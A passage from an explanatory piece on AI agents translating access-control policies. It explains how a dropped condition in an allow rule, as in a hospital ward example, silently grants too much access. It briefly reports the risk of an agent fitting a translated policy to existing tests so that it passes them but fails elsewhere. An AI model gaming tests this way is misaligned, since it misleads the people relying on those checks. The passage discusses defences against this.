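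Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an AI agent may fit a translated policy too closely to the existing tests, so that the policy passes them but fails on other requests. It recommends adding proofs. Invariants like Tether's could catch such a policy if they are stated correctly.

The effect of a lost condition depends on the kind of rule. When a prohibition loses a condition, as in the calendar example, the engine blocks too much, and users will probably complain. But suppose a hospital's rule allows nurses to read the records of patients on their own ward, and the translation leaves out "on their own ward". Every nurse can then read every patient's record. Every request the hospital meant to allow still works, so users have no reason to complain.
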